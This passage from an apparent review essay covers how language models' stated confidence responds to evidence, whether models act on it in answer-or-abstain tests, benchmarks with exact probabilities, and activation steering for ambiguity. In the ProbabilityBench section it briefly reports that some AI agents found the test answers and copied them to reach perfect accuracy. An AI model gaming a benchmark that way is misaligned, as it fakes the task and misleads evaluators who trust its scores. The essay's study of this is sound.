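Correct explanations raised all three measures of confidence. Irrelevant explanations should have left confidence unchanged, but they tended to lower stated confidence and token probability. Accuracy fell too, so some of that drop may have been appropriate. When the researchers strengthened the evidence, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source rather than an anonymous post, stated confidence and sampling agreement rose, but token probability did not.

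False explanations reliably lowered only GPT-4o's stated confidence. Kim and colleagues count the lack of a reliable drop elsewhere as a departure from probability theory, but they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. On maths problems, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. If the model had switched to the answer that the explanation supported, we should expect greater confidence in that answer from a reader who trusts the text. A cleaner test would measure confidence in one fixed claim before and after the evidence.

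*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models often got the size of an update wrong when they answered without reasoning, even though the correct update had a simple formula.

The mixed explanations in the third row most resemble a contested question, where people usually hear arguments on both sides. GPT-4o did almost as well with them as with purely correct ones, perhaps because it could already recognize the true sentences. On inheritance tax, the same tendency would lead a model to accept the arguments that fit its existing answer, which an observer could mistake for good judgement.

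### Action

If a model is 60% sure of something, it should act accordingly. As in the answer-or-pass test by Ghosh and colleagues, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model's decision with its own confidence.

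Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost everything. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were the right ones given its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

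The researchers also applied the formula to each model's stated confidence and used the result to decide whether it should answer or abstain. Scores improved for all ten models. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.537 to −0.087. But all ten still scored below 0, which a model would have scored by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was too high to guide these decisions well, even when they were forced to follow it.

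*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to show the opposite. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions with an added option to abstain. Confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second. Token probability and stated confidence each helped predict abstention, although stated confidence was worse at identifying correct answers. Adding a pattern of high confidence to Gemma 3's activations made it abstain less often, and adding the reverse pattern made it abstain more often.

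This steering result is slightly circular. The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly favored its answer over abstaining with questions on which it favored its answer only slightly. The pattern may therefore include a bias against abstaining as well as confidence.

The two studies are compatible because the abstention study tests which questions a model skips under a given prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues test whether it skips more when the penalty for mistakes is larger. A model could skip the questions it is least sure of without skipping more as the penalty rises. The prompts differed too. In the abstention study's second round, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later round, the prompt gave a confidence threshold, so the model didn't need to derive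 one from a penalty. The abstention study also excluded a Llama model from its analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, and the models in Wang and colleagues' study also rarely abstained.

More capable models seem to act more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the strongest models, a single number inferred for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the other responses well. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as the number inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the framing, and these models often required a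 higher probability to make a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

The thresholds in that study ran from 5% to 33%, so it didn't test whether models hold back when the threshold is 91% or 99%. The study also found that a model's belief can depend on the run. In two models, about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written beforehand. A mismatch between a probability from one run and a decision from another may therefore only reflect different reasoning in the two runs.

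A model might also have information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about a patient's condition, adding the model's decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. The decisions did add information, but only a little for the strongest models. This test assumes nothing about how the model weighs good and bad outcomes, but it requires known correct answers, so it can't be used on a moral dilemma.

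A model can also pass the action test while being wrong, for example if it is 99% sure of a false claim and bets heavily on it.

### Questions with a known probability

In real life, a company either defaults on its debts or doesn't, and the outcome doesn't reveal whether its chance of default was 12% or 40%. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing worlds in which they can compute the chance exactly. The three worlds simulate peer review, company defaults, and audits of whether an AI agent has hidden a secret in a file name. In each, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. Averaging over the hidden facts gives the exact probability. One memo describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument and modest novelty, whose chance of acceptance is 86%. An ideal reader would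 say 86%, because nothing in the memo could justify more certainty.

Knowing the exact probabilities allows a stricter test than calibration. Suppose half of all companies have a 10% chance of default and the other half 50%. A model that gives every company a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of them default. But its average error against the exact probabilities is 0.15 bits, by the measure Tomov and colleagues used for ambiguous questions.

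Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the best probabilities for peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two worlds. Models built for making decisions rather than writing text usually offered better value for their cost.

The benchmark also shows why matching the outcomes isn't enough. Some AI agents found the test answers and reached perfect accuracy by copying them, but they did worse on average than an ideal reader of the memos when scored against the exact probabilities. For example, if the paper with an 86% chance of acceptance were rejected, a copying agent would answer "rejected", which had only a 14% chance of being right given the memo.

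As with contested questions, the best available answer in these simulated cases is uncertain. But here the uncertainty all comes from hidden facts, and the researchers wrote the rule that turns facts into outcomes. No one can write such a rule for whether inheritance tax is fair without first taking a side. A good score shows that a model can report intermediate probabilities accurately when they exist. That skill is useful, but the score is little help in judging the model's 60% confidence in an answer to a moral question.

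### A signal of ambiguity inside the model

All these tests use what the model writes or the probabilities behind it. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for ambiguity in the activations. They took pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other a clear rewrite, and averaged the difference between their activations $h$ over $N$ pairs:

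$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(x_i^{\text{ambiguous}}) - h(x_i^{\text{clear}})\bigr)$$

They then added $v$ to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged whether a sentence was ambiguous. The effect was stronger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, which suggests that $v$ has something to do with ambiguity, but the difference was weak. When asked for the birth year of the current Dalai Lama, a model normally said the question was unambiguous. With $v$ added, it called the wording slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. That is a poor reason, since the question specified the current one.

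Steering improved calibration only occasionally. Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned models while penalizing changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. This improved calibration considerably, with little effect on accuracy, and worked better than ordinary fine-tuning or using random directions. The ambiguity directions therefore seem to have contributed to the improvement. But most of the gain came from reducing overconfidence, and measuring it required an answer key.

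An internal signal could still be useful for contested questions. If a model's stated confidence that a post is harmful is 95%, but its activations resemble those for ambiguous sentences, someone should probably check which meaning of "harmful" the model used. Nobody has shown that the signal works this way, and it would not cover disputes over values, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, where the question is clear but people disagree about the answer.

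### Passing every test and being wrong

Two models can pass every test of behavior in this section and hold almost opposite views, so at least one of them is badly wrong if there is a fact about the matter. In a hypothetical example, one model is 95% confident that inheritance tax is unfair and the other is 5% confident. Each gives the opposite claim the remaining probability, keeps its figure under every rewording and makes the choices that its figure implies. Both are then given an argument that they rate as twice as likely to come up if the tax is unfair as if it is not. The first model correctly raises its confidence from 95% to 97.4%, and the second from 5% to 9.5%.

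Coherence alone can't choose between them because it constrains how a model's figures relate to one another, not how high they are. This also makes it risky as a training goal. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for avoiding Dutch books, but a model could earn the full reward by being completely certain of one consistent set of opinions. Adding a penalty for inaccurate forecasts would prevent this on questions that have outcomes, but no such penalty would be available for questions of value.

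Some evidence suggests that more coherent models are also more accurate. Across the 15 models in the stock study, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91, so the more coherent models usually forecast better. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and differences in general ability could explain the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show that the most coherent model has the best moral views, because those views may come from the preferences of the people who rated its training responses.

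More evidence can bring the two models' confidence closer if both weigh it the same way. Five independent arguments, each twice as likely if the tax is unfair as if it is fair, would raise the second model's confidence from 5% to about 63%. But disputes about values are partly disputes about how much each argument should count. If the second model treats the arguments as equally likely either way, its confidence should stay at 5% however many it is given.
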